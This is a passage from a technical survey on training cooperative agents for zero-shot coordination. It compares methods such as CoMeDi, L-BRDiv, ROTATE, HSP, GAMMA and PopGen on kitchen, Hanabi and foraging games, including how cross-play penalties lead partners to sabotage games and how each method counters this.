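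A chef has six actions, so a handshake of two opening moves allows 36 different signals, and 36 partners could use the same convention while scoring zero with one another. If rewards shrink by 1% per step, the two-step delay lowers the self-play score by about 2%. Learning a new division of labour may be much harder than learning a handshake.

The derivation of the penalty shows where the loophole comes from. Sarkar and colleagues judge a pool by how well its most suitable member would do with each possible stranger, averaged over strangers. Adding $\pi_n$ raises this average by at least

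$$p(\pi_n)\left[J(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\max_{k<n}J(\pi_n,\pi_k)\right],$$

where $p(\pi_n)$ is the probability that a stranger plays like $\pi_n$. Training ignores $p(\pi_n)$ because nobody knows it. A partner with a secret handshake therefore counts as a full addition to the pool, although hardly any stranger would behave that way.

Such partners are also hard to learn from. Rahman and colleagues note that the cooperator earns a good score only if it happens to produce the right signal while exploring. With 36 equally likely two-move signals, that happens in about 3% of attempts, and the cooperator then learns a signal that no stranger will recognise. Rahman and colleagues nevertheless argue against excluding saboteurs from a pool, since a real teammate might behave like one.

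Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani measured sabotage in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*. They ended the episode whenever an agent crossed a boundary around the rendezvous area, which gave agents an easy way to ruin a game. They trained eight agents with each method. LIPO's agents ended 59% of cross-play episodes by crossing the boundary, averaged over agents. They also did poorly with copies of themselves, scoring 2.1 in self-play compared with 30.7 for CoMeDi's agents.

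The test encourages sabotage because it has eight agents and only four landmarks. Unless the agents pick landmarks according to where they start, some have to share a landmark, and sabotage is then an easy way to avoid the penalty.

### Mixed-play

In CoMeDi, Sarkar and colleagues address this problem by adding a third kind of episode, called mixed-play, which makes the partner practise cooperating in situations that look like cross-play.

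1. Pick a random step at which to switch.
2. Until then, decide at every step and for each player whether the new partner or its most compatible pool member chooses the action. Discard the rewards from this part.
3. From the switch onwards, let the new partner control both players, and train it on the rewards from this part only.

The full objective is

$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\lambda J(\pi_n,\pi^*)+\beta J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*),$$

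where $\pi^*$ is the most compatible pool member, $J_M$ is the mixed-play score, and $\beta$ is its weight. In the landmark example, the partner with the handshake reaches the switch without having seen its signal. Both copies then stand still and score 0. If $\beta=1$, and a pair that meets after the switch scores 1, the totals become 1.5 for repeating west, 2 for going east and 1 for the handshake. Sabotage is now the worst of the three.

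The weight $\beta$ needs tuning. Sarkar and colleagues show this with a game in which two players stand on a line with five positions. On each of two turns, both players must move one or two positions left or right. They gain a point whenever they land on the same position, lose a little for any distance between them, and lose more if one steps off the end. The first partner earned the maximum of 2.0 when paired with a copy of itself, and broke ties mostly by moving right. The ideal second partner would prefer moving left, and the researchers wrote a left-leaning test partner to check this.

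| Weight $\beta$ | Self-play score | Score with the first partner | Cross-play games in which a player steps off | Score with the left-leaning test partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 1.23 |

The second partner with the lowest cross-play score was not the most useful one. That partner was trained without mixed-play, and its score is low partly because players sometimes walk off the line. The partner trained with $\beta=0.5$ is more compatible with the first one, but it plays perfectly with its copy and best with the left-leaning test partner. At $\beta=1$ the correction goes too far, and 24% of cross-play games reach the perfect score, so the second partner often repeats the first one's convention.

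In the rendezvous test by Loo and colleagues, LIPO's agents sabotaged cross-play by crossing the boundary in 59% of episodes on average. CoMeDi, which uses mixed-play, reduced the average to 9%. Its first six agents never crossed the boundary, but the seventh did in 17.5% of episodes and the eighth in 57%. By then, earlier agents had probably used all four landmarks. A designer who asks for more partners than the task has conventions may therefore get saboteurs even with mixed-play.

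Teiletche and colleagues used scripted test partners to compare CoMeDi cooperators with ones from self-play pools, Fictitious Co-Play and MEP. On the landmark task, CoMeDi averaged 1.56 points out of 2, against 1.01 for self-play. The difference was larger with each cooperator's worst test partner, where CoMeDi scored 1.40, MEP scored 0.62, and self-play and Fictitious Co-Play scored zero. These results would be expected if CoMeDi's pool covers more landmarks.

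In the kitchen, the CoMeDi cooperator earned 141 and 112 points with the two partners that only plate and serve, while the self-play cooperator earned nothing with either. But with a partner that loads and starts the pots, the CoMeDi cooperator earned only 81 points, compared with 242 for the self-play cooperator. The CoMeDi cooperator had learned to load pots and neglected serving, the reverse of the self-play cooperator's bias.

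CoMeDi had the lowest average scores of any method in the study's other two tasks, foraging and the hunt for rabbits and stags. It did badly in both even with the partners it had trained with. In foraging, it scored 0.48 with them, while the self-play cooperator scored 0.78 with its own. The cause may be the partners' skill or the way the cooperator learned, because CoMeDi's cooperator imitates each partner's self-play games while the others practise with the partners directly. A lack of variety would not explain low scores with familiar partners.

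### Reinterpreting hidden cards in Hanabi

*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, by Cui, Lupu and colleagues, closes the loophole differently, by relying on hidden information. Hanabi has cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team builds one pile per colour in ascending order. Playing a card that doesn't come next on its pile costs the team one of its three lives. Losing the third life ends the game, and researchers normally score such a game as zero. An agent that recognises an unfamiliar partner can therefore force a score of zero by playing three unplayable cards, and agents trained only to minimise cross-play scores deliberately played such cards.

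The fix, ADVERSITY, uses the fact that players cannot see their own cards. A player that receives an unexpected hint from a partner with another convention could take it as a sign of cross-play and start sabotaging the game. To prevent this, a belief model, a network trained to estimate what is hidden, supplies a made-up history that fits everything the player has observed. Sarkar and colleagues explain that the same observations then become equally likely in self-play and cross-play. The player cannot tell which it is in, and sabotage would risk lowering its self-play score.

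ADVERSITY cannot work in the standard kitchen, where both chefs see everything, so there is no hidden state to reinterpret. It also takes a lot of computation for large pools because, as Loo and colleagues point out, it has to train several belief models. Mixed-play needs neither hidden information nor a belief model, but it requires agents that can take over a game partway through.

### Requiring a partner for whom the behaviour makes sense

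*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) requires the partner's policy to be a best response to at least one possible teammate. In its example game, action E gives the pair −1 whatever the other player does. An adversarial partner rewarded for low scores would always choose E, and its teammate could learn nothing. The requirement rules out E because it is never the best reply. The adversary may still choose D, which fails against A but is the best reply to B. Its teammate can then improve by playing B more often.

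To enforce the condition, each partner trains with its own helper agent, called a manipulator, and tries only to score as highly as possible with it. The manipulator calculates how changes in its own play would alter the partner's next learning step, and adjusts its play so that the partner learns habits that score badly with the other partners. Lauffer and colleagues discard the manipulators after training, and report that this method eliminated the sabotage seen with earlier methods that minimise cross-play.

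The condition alone would not exclude the handshake. The partner that steps back and then goes west is a best response to its own copy, because it does everything needed to score, and what it does after a missing signal doesn't affect that score. *ROTATE* makes the general objection that a partner can respond perfectly to one teammate and still sabotage situations that this teammate never reaches. Lauffer and colleagues reduce this risk by also training each partner in ordinary play with the others, at a low weight.

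### Partners that need different responses

LIPO and CoMeDi score a partner by how well it plays with a copy of itself, so a chef that only loads pots scores poorly because neither copy serves the soup. BRDiv and its successor L-BRDiv instead train each partner $p_i$ with a separate agent $c_i$, which learns to be its best response. The chef that loads pots can then be paired with one that serves.

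With $K$ such pairs, L-BRDiv maximises the pairs' total reward,

$$J(c_1,p_1)+J(c_2,p_2)+\cdots+J(c_K,p_K),$$

subject to two constraints for every $i$ and every $j\neq i$:

$$J(c_j,p_i)+\tau\le J(c_i,p_i),\qquad J(c_i,p_j)+\tau\le J(c_i,p_i).$$

Under the first constraint, every other agent must do worse with partner $i$ than agent $i$ does. Under the second, agent $i$ must do worse with every other partner than with partner $i$. The small margin $\tau$ prevents duplicates, which would otherwise satisfy both constraints with equality. The goal is a pool of partners that together require every response in the minimum coverage set, the smallest set that contains a best response to every possible partner.

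BRDiv has no such constraints. It adds the gaps between own-pair and cross-pair rewards to the objective and gives each gap the same fixed weight $w$. The three-action game from the theory section shows how this fails. In that game, two players earn 10 if both choose A, and 6 if both choose B or both choose C. They earn nothing if one chooses A and the other B, and 4 if only one chooses C.

| Pool | Own-pair rewards | Sum of the 12 gaps | Total |
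|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 22 | 56 | $22+56w$ |
| A, A, B | 26 | 64 | $26+64w$ |

The pool with two A-pairs scores higher than the complete pool for every positive $w$. C has small gaps because it works tolerably with A and B, and the objective counts small gaps as a lack of variety. But the best response to a C-partner differs from the best response to an A- or B-partner.

L-BRDiv gives each gap its own weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts it during training. The weight rises while the gap is smaller than $\tau$ and falls towards zero once the gap is large enough. In the pool A, A, B, the gaps between the two A-pairs are zero, so their weights keep rising until duplication is no longer an advantage. In the pool A, B, C, every gap is at least 2, which satisfies the constraints if $\tau$ is small. Making A and B less compatible then brings no further benefit.

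Rahman and colleagues compared L-BRDiv with BRDiv and LIPO in four games, with four training seeds each. They used each method to build a pool of partners, trained cooperators on those pools, and tested the cooperators with hand-written partners.

| Game | What the pair must do | Responses L-BRDiv found | Result for the cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-action game | Choose actions that pay well together | 3 of 3 | Clearly better than with BRDiv or LIPO |
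| Reaching | Arrive at the same corner together, all corners equal | 4 of 4 | About equal, BRDiv slightly ahead |
| Weighted reaching | Arrive at corners that pay well together | 4 of 4 | Clearly better |
| Foraging | Collect three objects jointly, in any order | 4 or 5 of 6 | Clearly better |

In weighted reaching, two of the corners are worth 10 when both agents go there, and the other two are worth 8. The agents still get 6 if one goes to a 10-point corner and the other to an 8-point corner. BRDiv and LIPO missed some of the four responses, and Rahman and colleagues show that no fixed weight would make either method's objective favour the full set. They show the same for the three-action game, where both methods found only two responses. In plain reaching, the agents get nothing for going to different corners, and all three methods found every response.

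These results support using learned weights where conventions are partly compatible, but they provide less evidence about sabotage. In the three-action game, the researchers hid the teammate's actions so that neither agent could react to a signal. They left combining L-BRDiv with a remedy for sabotage to future work.

### The cost of comparing every pair

An ordinary self-play run needs games between an agent and its copy. Cross-play minimisation also needs games with the pool members, so the number of games grows with the pool. Loo and colleagues calculate that each update takes $bm$ games under LIPO and $b(m+1)$ under CoMeDi, where $b$ is the number of games in a batch and $m$ is the current number of agents. If LIPO's count applied to partners added one at a time, each trained for the same number of updates, a pool of eight would take as many games as $1+2+\cdots+8=36$ self-play runs,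 and a pool of 16 would take as many as 136.

L-BRDiv has a similar problem. It picks an agent and a partner at random for each update, so with six pairs, five out of six updates use cross-play.

Loo and colleagues tried to reduce the number of real games needed for training by using a world model, a network that learns to predict what happens next in the game. Their method, XPM-WM, first trains the model together with one self-play agent. The model receives both players' actions and predicts what each will observe, whether the episode will end, and which events will occur, such as a chef delivering a soup. Each later agent trains mostly on games simulated by the model, while a fixed number of real games per update keeps the model accurate.

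The model also replaces mixed-play, because the agent can practise cooperating in imagined self-play games that start from any situation that occurred in a real cross-play game. CoMeDi gets only one such starting point from each mixed-play episode. In the rendezvous test, where the researchers used the exact rules of motion instead of a learned model, sabotage fell to 1.1%. However, self-play scores were 21.5, compared with 30.7 for CoMeDi. The test also counted only exits across the boundary as sabotage, so it would have missed an agent that sabotaged by standing still.

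In the kitchen game, XPM-WM needed more real game steps than ordinary self-play to train the first agent, but the number of steps then grew only in proportion to the size of the pool. The number of value-estimating networks grows faster than the pool, because XPM-WM trains a separate one for each agent's self-play and for each pairing, which makes 36 for eight agents.

The resulting partners looked more distinct than those of LIPO and CoMeDi. The table gives the average number of dishes served across the five standard layouts. The last two columns show results for cooperators trained with each pool, and the final column excludes test partners produced by the cooperator's own method.

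| Method | Partners with their copies | Partners with one another | Cooperator with all test partners | Cooperator with partners from the other two methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIPO | 8.95 | 1.32 | 5.66 | 5.65 |
| CoMeDi | 9.35 | 2.80 | 5.11 | 4.55 |
| XPM-WM | 12.36 | 0.42 | 5.80 | 5.53 |

XPM-WM has by far the widest gap between self-play and cross-play, but its cooperators did only slightly better than LIPO's overall, and slightly worse when they met only partners from other methods. But in a version of the kitchen where chefs see only the squares around them, the XPM-WM cooperator scored highest with all three groups of test partners.

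The gap is also hard to interpret. In Asymmetric Advantages, XPM-WM partners served 18.3 dishes when paired with copies of themselves and 0.8 when paired with one another. The drop could occur because both chefs keep trying to load the pots, or because they stop working when they detect an unfamiliar partner.

Cooperators trained with Fictitious Co-Play partners did about as well when those partners came from a world model, but with MEP partners, the average fell from 6.25 dishes to 3.38. Loo and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate because MEP's bonus depends on accurate predictions of every earlier partner's actions.

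### Choosing partners by the cooperator's regret

The methods so far compare partners with one another, but a cooperator may already work well with a partner that the rest of the pool cannot work with. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) therefore trains new partners to score poorly with the current cooperator but well in self-play. If the cooperator's score with a new partner is far enough below its score with a known one, the two partners' policies must differ by at least a certain amount.

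*ROTATE* develops this idea using the cooperator's regret. For a cooperator $c$ and partner $p$, this is

$$J(b_p,p)-J(c,p),$$

where $b_p$ is a best response to $p$. Suppose the cooperator can meet partners in the west and north but not in the east. An east-going partner would earn 2 with its best response and 0 with the cooperator, so the regret is 2. If the cooperator has learned to follow its partner anywhere, the regret is zero and another east-going partner would teach it nothing. Cross-play minimisation would add that partner anyway if the pool lacked one.

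Training alternates between two phases. First, the cooperator stays fixed while a new partner and its best response learn to maximise the regret. Then the cooperator trains with partners drawn evenly from all those made so far. If the cooperator forgets how to play with a partner that goes west, the next partner may go west again, even though the pool already contains one that does. Cooperators trained without the stored partners did worse on every task except Asymmetric Advantages.

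Regret alone leaves the loophole open, because a partner with a handshake earns 2 with its copy and 0 with the cooperator. Requiring partners to do well from the start of the game does not help either, since this one does. ROTATE therefore also rewards the partner for what it and its best response can still achieve from situations that arose with the cooperator. Like mixed-play, this makes it costly to give up after a missing signal. If $\Lambda$ is the total weight on these competence rewards, the average return that the partner and its best response can earn from the situations in training is at least

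$$\frac{\Lambda}{\Lambda+2}R_{\max}+\frac{2}{\Lambda+2}R_{\min}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the highest average return any partner could reach with its best response, and $R_{\min}$ is the lowest any partner could produce with the cooperator. If $R_{\max}$ is 10 and $R_{\min}$ is 0, a weight of 2 guarantees an average of 5 and a weight of 8 guarantees 8. The guarantee applies to a partner that fully maximises the objective, which a trained network may not do.

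The study checked for sabotage in a five-turn matching game where either player can end the game for a 1-point penalty. When regret was measured only from the start of the game, the last partner trained was almost certain to end the game in more than a third of the 341 possible situations. Under the full ROTATE objective, the probability of ending the game was close to zero in every situation.

The main comparison covered foraging and the five standard kitchens, with six training seeds and 9 to 13 test partners per task. ROTATE had the highest average score on five of the six tasks. CoMeDi was the strongest existing method, which the study attributes to the similarity between mixed-play and ROTATE's objective. BRDiv did comparatively poorly, although it produced some of the test partners.

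In Asymmetric Advantages, the best cooperator was trained with partners whose only objective was to minimize its score. Each chef in that layout can cook alone, so the cooperator can still learn with a hostile partner. The same method did worst in foraging and Forced Coordination, where no agent can score without help.

Raising the competence weights, which makes training partners more cooperative, improved both training scores and scores with unfamiliar partners in foraging. In Counter Circuit, training scores rose steadily with the weights, but scores with unfamiliar partners were highest at intermediate weights. A designer therefore still has to tune the weights for each task, and testing a new setting takes a lot of compute because ROTATE trains every partner and its best response from scratch. A poorly trained best response also makes the measured regret too low, so the cooperator appears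 to have less to learn from that partner than it does.

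## Experiments that give partners other goals, human data or written roles

Self-play, diversity bonuses and cross-play penalties all train partners to earn the game's reward. A way of playing that earns slightly less than another may never enter the pool, even though many people would choose it. Other methods instead base partners' behaviour on random preferences, recorded play or role descriptions written by a language model.

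### Partners with preferences

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows a population settling on one strategy in a kitchen called Distant Tomato. The chefs can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but tomato soup takes more walking. Every policy in the Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) pool cooked only onion soup, and so did the cooperator trained with that pool. When a human partner started a tomato soup, the cooperator added onions and made it worthless. Because the policies share this bias, adding more seeds would mostly add more policies that cook onion soup.

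Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), gives each partner a private reward at every step:

$$R_w=w_1n_1+w_2n_2+\cdots+w_mn_m.$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of times event $j$ happens in that step, such as picking up a dish or putting a tomato in a pot, and $w_j$ is a random weight. A partner with a positive weight on tomatoes and a negative one on onions will make tomato soup even though it is slower. The following steps build and use the pool.

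1. Draw many sets of weights. For each set, train a partner on its private reward together with a second agent that receives only the game's reward.
2. Count the events in each pair's games and keep the partners whose counts differ most.
3. Add an equal number of MEP partners, which pursue the game's reward.
4. Train the cooperator with the whole pool on the game's reward.

Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy, some private reward makes that policy a stable outcome of step 1. This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because a reward that is always zero satisfies it by making every policy equally good. In practice, the list of events limits which preferences can appear, just as it limits what Wang and colleagues can detect by counting events.

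Many sets of weights lead to the same behaviour, so step 2 is needed. The researchers trained 36 partners with preferences, kept 18, and added 18 from MEP. Keeping all 36 enlarged the pool to 54, but the cooperator then did worse with a human proxy in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Leaving out the MEP partners also lowered the score in Counter Circuit.

The filter adds up the differences between every pair of partners, so it can still select duplicates. Suppose it compares partners only by how many onions they pot. Four partners that pot 0, 0, 10 and 10 onions have a total difference of 40, while four that pot 0, 3, 7 and 10 have a total of 34. The filter would select the first group, even though it contains two pairs of duplicates.

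For the main test, Yu and colleagues wrote partners with strong habits and used them to compare HSP with FCP, MEP and TrajeDi, each with a pool of 36. The table gives the average reward per episode.

| Layout | What the test partner does | Best of the three older methods | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | Pots onions | 335 | 377 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Pots onions half the time, delivers soup the other half | 299 | 300 |
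| Coordination Ring | Puts onions on counters | 124 | 121 |
| Coordination Ring | Puts dishes on counters | 107 | 115 |
| Counter Circuit | Puts onions on counters | 89 | 108 |
| Counter Circuit | Puts dishes on counters | 57 | 79 |
| Distant Tomato | Pots tomatoes | 23 | 278 |
| Distant Tomato | Pots tomatoes half the time, delivers soup the other half | 180 | 235 |
| Many Orders | Pots tomatoes | 283 | 318 |
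| Many Orders | Pots tomatoes half the time, delivers soup the other half | 329 | 325 |

HSP's gain was by far the largest with the partner that only pots tomatoes in Distant Tomato, where the older methods' cooperators were strongly biased towards onions. The difference is modest in most other rows, and HSP is slightly behind in two. The test also suits HSP. None of the scripted partners was in its pool, but each repeats one or two events, a habit that random event weights tend to produce.

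Human proxies were available only for kitchens without tomatoes. When paired with them, HSP did slightly better than the other methods in Asymmetric Advantages and about as well as the best of them in two other layouts. Yu and colleagues also tested the cooperators with 60 volunteers. In Distant Tomato, only the HSP cooperator correctly added tomatoes to a pot that already held some, which it did 1.4 times per game on average. It also put a wrong ingredient into such pots about half as often as the others.

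### Specialists for groups of partners

Partners' preferences can make a pool so varied that a single cooperator struggles to learn from it. Yu and colleagues found that when training batches were small, the cooperator's training became unstable and broke down in three of five layouts. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* suggests that a single cooperator may also settle on one compromise policy for every partner.

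The study illustrates this with a guessing game of 16 rounds. In each round, a sender sees a number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions. The guesser sees the action and either names a number, scoring 1 if right and −1 if wrong, or passes and scores 0. The game then reveals the number. There are 24 ways to give each number its own action, and separately trained pairs can settle on different ones. A single guesser trained with all the senders in a pool adapted poorly as the pool grew.

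The guesser had enough information to do better. It could pass the first time it saw each action, note the number revealed, and guess that number whenever the action came up again. This would earn about 12 of the 16 points on average with any sender that uses a different action for each number. A larger pool does not make this strategy less effective, so the poor result points to difficulty in learning to adapt.

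The proposed remedy trains several cooperators and chooses among them during play. It groups partners that score well together and trains one specialist for each group. It also trains a network for each group to predict a partner's next job, such as fetching an onion or delivering a soup, and a general network to do the same for partners from all the groups. At every step with a new partner, the program finds the group whose network's predictions have best matched the general network's so far, and lets that group's specialist act. The method's name comes from "theory of mind", the ability to infer what others intend or believe.

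The kitchen partners came from a milder version of HSP's procedure. Each partner kept the game's reward and received a random bonus or penalty for each of six events, including potting an onion and picking up a plate. The bonuses and penalties were larger for rarer events, so that potting three onions did not automatically count for more than collecting one soup.

With pools of ten partners, the specialists matched or beat a single cooperator in six of seven layouts when the chefs saw the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they saw only part of it. The researchers then varied the pool from 5 to 75 partners in Counter Circuit and tested each cooperator with 25 new partners. Both methods scored higher with larger pools, but the specialists improved more.

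This result differs from that of Wang and colleagues, who found that larger populations made a clear difference only in kitchens with several recipes. One reason may be that the 25 test partners came from the same random-reward procedure as the training pool, so each extra training partner made the pool more likely to contain a partner similar to one of them. The experiment does not show whether training with 75 such partners would prepare a cooperator for a person or for a partner produced by another method.

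### Sampling new partners from recorded play

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, replace the list of partners with a model that can generate new ones. Their method, GAMMA, starts from recordings of people or simulated agents playing together. An encoder network compresses one player's behaviour in a game into a short list of numbers, $z$, which might capture the player's skill or preferred job. A decoder network uses $z$ to predict the player's actions. The two networks train together to maximise

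$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\left[\sum_t\ln p(a_t\mid z,h_t)\right]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\right).$$

Here $\tau$ is the recorded game, $a_t$ is the player's action at time $t$, $h_t$ is the history up to that point, $q$ is the encoder, and $p$ is the decoder. The first term is larger when the decoder predicts the actions well. The second, with weight $\beta$, keeps the values of $z$ close to a standard normal distribution, $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$. The designer can then draw a new $z$ from that distribution before each episode and let the decoder play as the partner. The cooperator learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, without imitating anyone.

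A new $z$ may fall between the values for two recorded players and produce a mixture of their styles. For example, a value between those for a chef that mostly loads pots and a chef that mostly serves might give one that does some of each. Liang and colleagues map the values of $z$ and show that generated partners spread over a wider area than the agents in the original pool. The spread alone does not prove that the generated partners use more strategies, because training pushes the model to fill the space of $z$ values and nearby values can produce nearly the same behaviour.

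Liang and colleagues trained cooperators either directly with FCP, MEP and CoMeDi pools or with GAMMA models of the same pools, then tested them with a human proxy. GAMMA improved the results of all three methods, with the largest gains in Counter Circuit and in Multi-strategy Counter, a new version of Counter Circuit with both onions and tomatoes. Since the model learned only from the original pool, the gains must come from how it varies or blends existing behaviour, or possibly from errors in its predictions. Partners that make mistakes may teach a cooperator to tolerate them, much as the less skilled partners do in FCP.

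Liang and colleagues also found a case in which the generative model could not help. The CoMeDi pool for Multi-strategy Counter contained no partners that used tomatoes, and the GAMMA model trained on it produced none either. CoMeDi's training keeps them out because if one partner pots an onion and another a tomato, the soup is ruined and the pair cannot recover. Mixed-play episodes, in which both partners act before one takes over, would then score badly. Mixed play is meant to guard against sabotage, but it can also exclude a valid strategy.

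Recordings of human play can also fill such gaps. Strouse and colleagues found that FCP beat a cooperator trained with a model of human play. Liang and colleagues found the reverse when they tested with people in Multi-strategy Counter, where a cooperator trained with a simple imitation of human players did better than those trained directly with any of the three simulated pools. The human data set was small, at 20 to 50 games, and training GAMMA on it alone helped in only one of two layouts.

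The researchers therefore trained the model on simulated games first and then adjusted it with the human games. They also averaged the $z$ values of the human games and drew new partners from around that average. This combination did best with people. The model learns how chefs behave in general from the simulated games and which behaviour is likely from the human games.

### When the partner is out of sight

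A generative model can produce less varied partners if its recordings show only part of the scene. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies kitchens in which each chef sees only a small square around itself. If two partners behave differently in response to something outside that square, their recordings can still look alike, so the encoder gives them similar values of $z$ and the generated partners become less distinct.

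To prevent this, the researchers first train an encoder on everything either chef can see. They then train a second encoder on only one chef's view, with a penalty when its values of $z$ differ from the first encoder's. The wider view helps organise the partners during training, but the generated partners and the cooperator still act on what they can see themselves.

In their method, Predicting Intention of Partner (PIP), the cooperator also has networks that estimate where the partner is and what it will do next. These networks learn from the partner's recorded position and actions during training, then rely on the cooperator's own observations during play.

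The table gives average rewards in a burrito kitchen with a 7-by-7 view and 12 held-out partners that have different preferences. GOAT is a related method that uses a generative model to find challenging partners.

| Layout | FCP | MEP | GAMMA | GOAT | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 142 | 116 | 163 | 166 | 249 |
| Hallway | 57 | 58 | 58 | 62 | 78 |
| Forced Coordination | 22 | 18 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
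| Ring | 48 | 51 | 49 | 77 | 126 |

PIP did clearly better everywhere except in Forced Coordination, where the differences were smaller than the reported errors. It also did better than GAMMA and GOAT in a version of Counter Circuit with a 5-by-5 view, in a mining game, and in the burrito kitchen with 66 people.

Yang and colleagues tested the two parts of the method separately and together in the Open layout. Improving only the generated partners raised the score from 163 to 182, a gain not much larger than the uncertainty in the two scores. Adding only the estimates of the partner's position and actions raised it to 183, and using both raised it to 249. A varied pool therefore helped much more when the cooperator could also keep track of its partner.

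### Roles written by a language model

PopGen takes its partners' roles from written descriptions and needs no recordings. Teiletche and colleagues use Google's Gemini 3 models for both writing and checking, in five steps.

1. Describe the game to the language model and ask for roles, such as a chef that specialises in bringing onions to the pot. The model gives several roles at a time, each with an estimate of its probability, and continues until there are twice as many as needed.
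2. Ask the model to merge similar roles and keep the best.
3. Ask it to turn each remaining description into a short program that chooses a partner's actions.
4. Run each program in several games with a fixed scripted partner. A model that can process images checks screenshots and game records to see whether the behaviour matches the description.
5. If too few games match, a second language model suggests corrections and the first rewrites the program. After at most five attempts, the version with the most matching games joins the pool.

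The first two steps are necessary because language models also produce repetitive descriptions. Teiletche and colleagues measured the repetition by turning each description into a vector of length 1 and averaging the distances between all pairs. The distance is 0 for identical descriptions and 1.41 for perpendicular vectors. Thirty descriptions from separate requests averaged 0.446, compared with 0.728 for PopGen's.

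Most of this gain came from asking for several roles at once, along with their probabilities, which makes the model more likely to include less obvious answers. That step alone scored 0.726. A language model rated quality out of 15, based on realism, relevance and specificity. Producing extra candidates and selecting among them mainly raised this rating, from 12.0 to 12.7. Separate requests had the highest rating, 14.5, so the added variety came with lower quality.

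These scores compare the descriptions, not the programs the cooperator plays with. "Brings onions to the pot quickly" and "keeps every pot supplied with ingredients" are worded differently, but both leave the plating and serving to the cooperator. Text distance can therefore overstate variety, much as differences between paths through the kitchen can.

The programs do not always play the role described. Teiletche and colleagues tested them from starting positions not used to refine them. Across the four tasks, the behaviour matched the description in 57% of games for the first version and 66% for the best version. In the kitchen, the share rose from 41% to 63%. One typical correction, in the foraging game, fixed a program that had confused north and south.

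The researchers also had the language model write a reward function for each role, then trained a partner on it. This resembles HSP, but the goal comes from a description instead of random weights. Only 43% of games matched the description, and cooperators trained with these partners did worse in all four tasks. An agent can often earn a written reward without behaving as intended. HSP is less affected because it does not need any particular partner to turn out as planned. Writing a program took 8 seconds on average, compared with 48 minutes to train a partner.

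### Missing roles and test scores

Teiletche and colleagues trained a cooperator with four PopGen partners and compared it with cooperators from the older methods. Each cooperator then played with four scripted partners whose descriptions the language model had never received. The table gives the average reward in the kitchen, with the standard deviation over five runs in brackets.

| Test partner | PopGen | CoMeDi | Self-play | FCP | MEP |
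|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loads and starts pots | 341 | 81 | 242 | 150 | 113 |
| Only loads pots | 36 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 17 |
| Fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 141 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Waits for the soup, then serves | 53 | 112 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 121 (59) | 86 (31) | 63 (65) | 41 (52) | 34 (38) |

The zero scores follow from the gap the audit found in the self-play pools. The self-play and FCP cooperators had practised with onion carriers, so they never loaded a pot and earned nothing with the two partners that only serve. MEP's cooperator put only about 0.3 onions per game into pots with those two.

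The PopGen cooperator changed jobs according to its partner. It served about eight soups per game with the partner that loads and starts pots, and it loaded and started pots for the two partners that serve. But with those two it used only about one onion per pot, potting about 5.2 onions and starting 4.9 pots per game. CoMeDi's cooperator used about three onions per pot, as the standard recipe requires, which may explain why it scored more than twice as much with the serving partners.

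PopGen's lead over CoMeDi in the kitchen is uncertain. PopGen averages 35 points more, but with only five runs of each method, the standard error of that difference is about 30. The lead also depends heavily on one test partner, the one that loads and starts pots. Without that partner, PopGen averages 47 and CoMeDi 88.

The results are clearer in foraging and in the hunt for rabbits and stags, where PopGen had the highest score with every test partner. With a partner that hunts only stags, its cooperator scored 1.81, compared with 1.15 for self-play. A description can put a stag hunter in the pool even if agents that learn from reward rarely discover how to hunt stags together. In the rendezvous task, PopGen's average of 1.70 was close to CoMeDi's 1.56, and the spread was again large.

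The older methods also used small pools. Self-play, MEP and CoMeDi each had four partners, and FCP used four training runs, far fewer than in its original study. The comparison therefore shows how each method does with about four roles or conventions. Larger pools might have helped the older methods in the rendezvous task, but more self-play runs would probably not have produced partners that serve in the kitchen task, since none of the 20 audited policies did so regularly.

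The test may favour PopGen because the test partners, like PopGen's training partners, are programs that follow a role that can be described in words. A language model asked for kitchen roles is likely to suggest an onion carrier and a server even if it has never seen the test. Each task had only four test partners, and Teiletche and colleagues did not test the cooperators with people, who may change roles partway through a game or play in ways that are hard to describe.

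### How many roles a pool needs

Teiletche and colleagues tested how the number of roles affects the cooperator by building kitchen pools of eight partners with one, two, three, four, six or eight different roles. Copies filled the remaining places in each pool, and every cooperator had the same amount of training. They generated five new sets of roles for each number of roles.

With one or two roles in the pool, every cooperator scored about zero with at least one of the four test partners. With three or more, the score with the worst partner rose sharply, to an average of up to 39. The average score across all test partners rose by 34% from three roles to four and changed little after that. This levelling off would be expected if later roles mostly required responses the cooperator had already learned.

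The pool's text diversity also levelled off after four roles, at about 0.51, which Teiletche and colleagues take as a sign that the first roles already cover most of the kitchen. But if the score includes the copies, it would level off even if each new role were as different as the last, because copies of the same role have a distance of zero from each other. A pool of eight would then reach 57% of its maximum diversity with two roles, 75% with three and 86% with four.

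Training with four roles did not reliably prevent failure either. In the main comparison, PopGen cooperators trained with four roles averaged 31 points with their worst partner, with a standard deviation of 45 over five runs. Scores in this kitchen cannot be negative, so one run must have scored at least 82 and the other four must have averaged less than 19. Most pools therefore still prepared the cooperator poorly for at least one of the four test partners.

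## Experiments that test whether partner diversity is the cause

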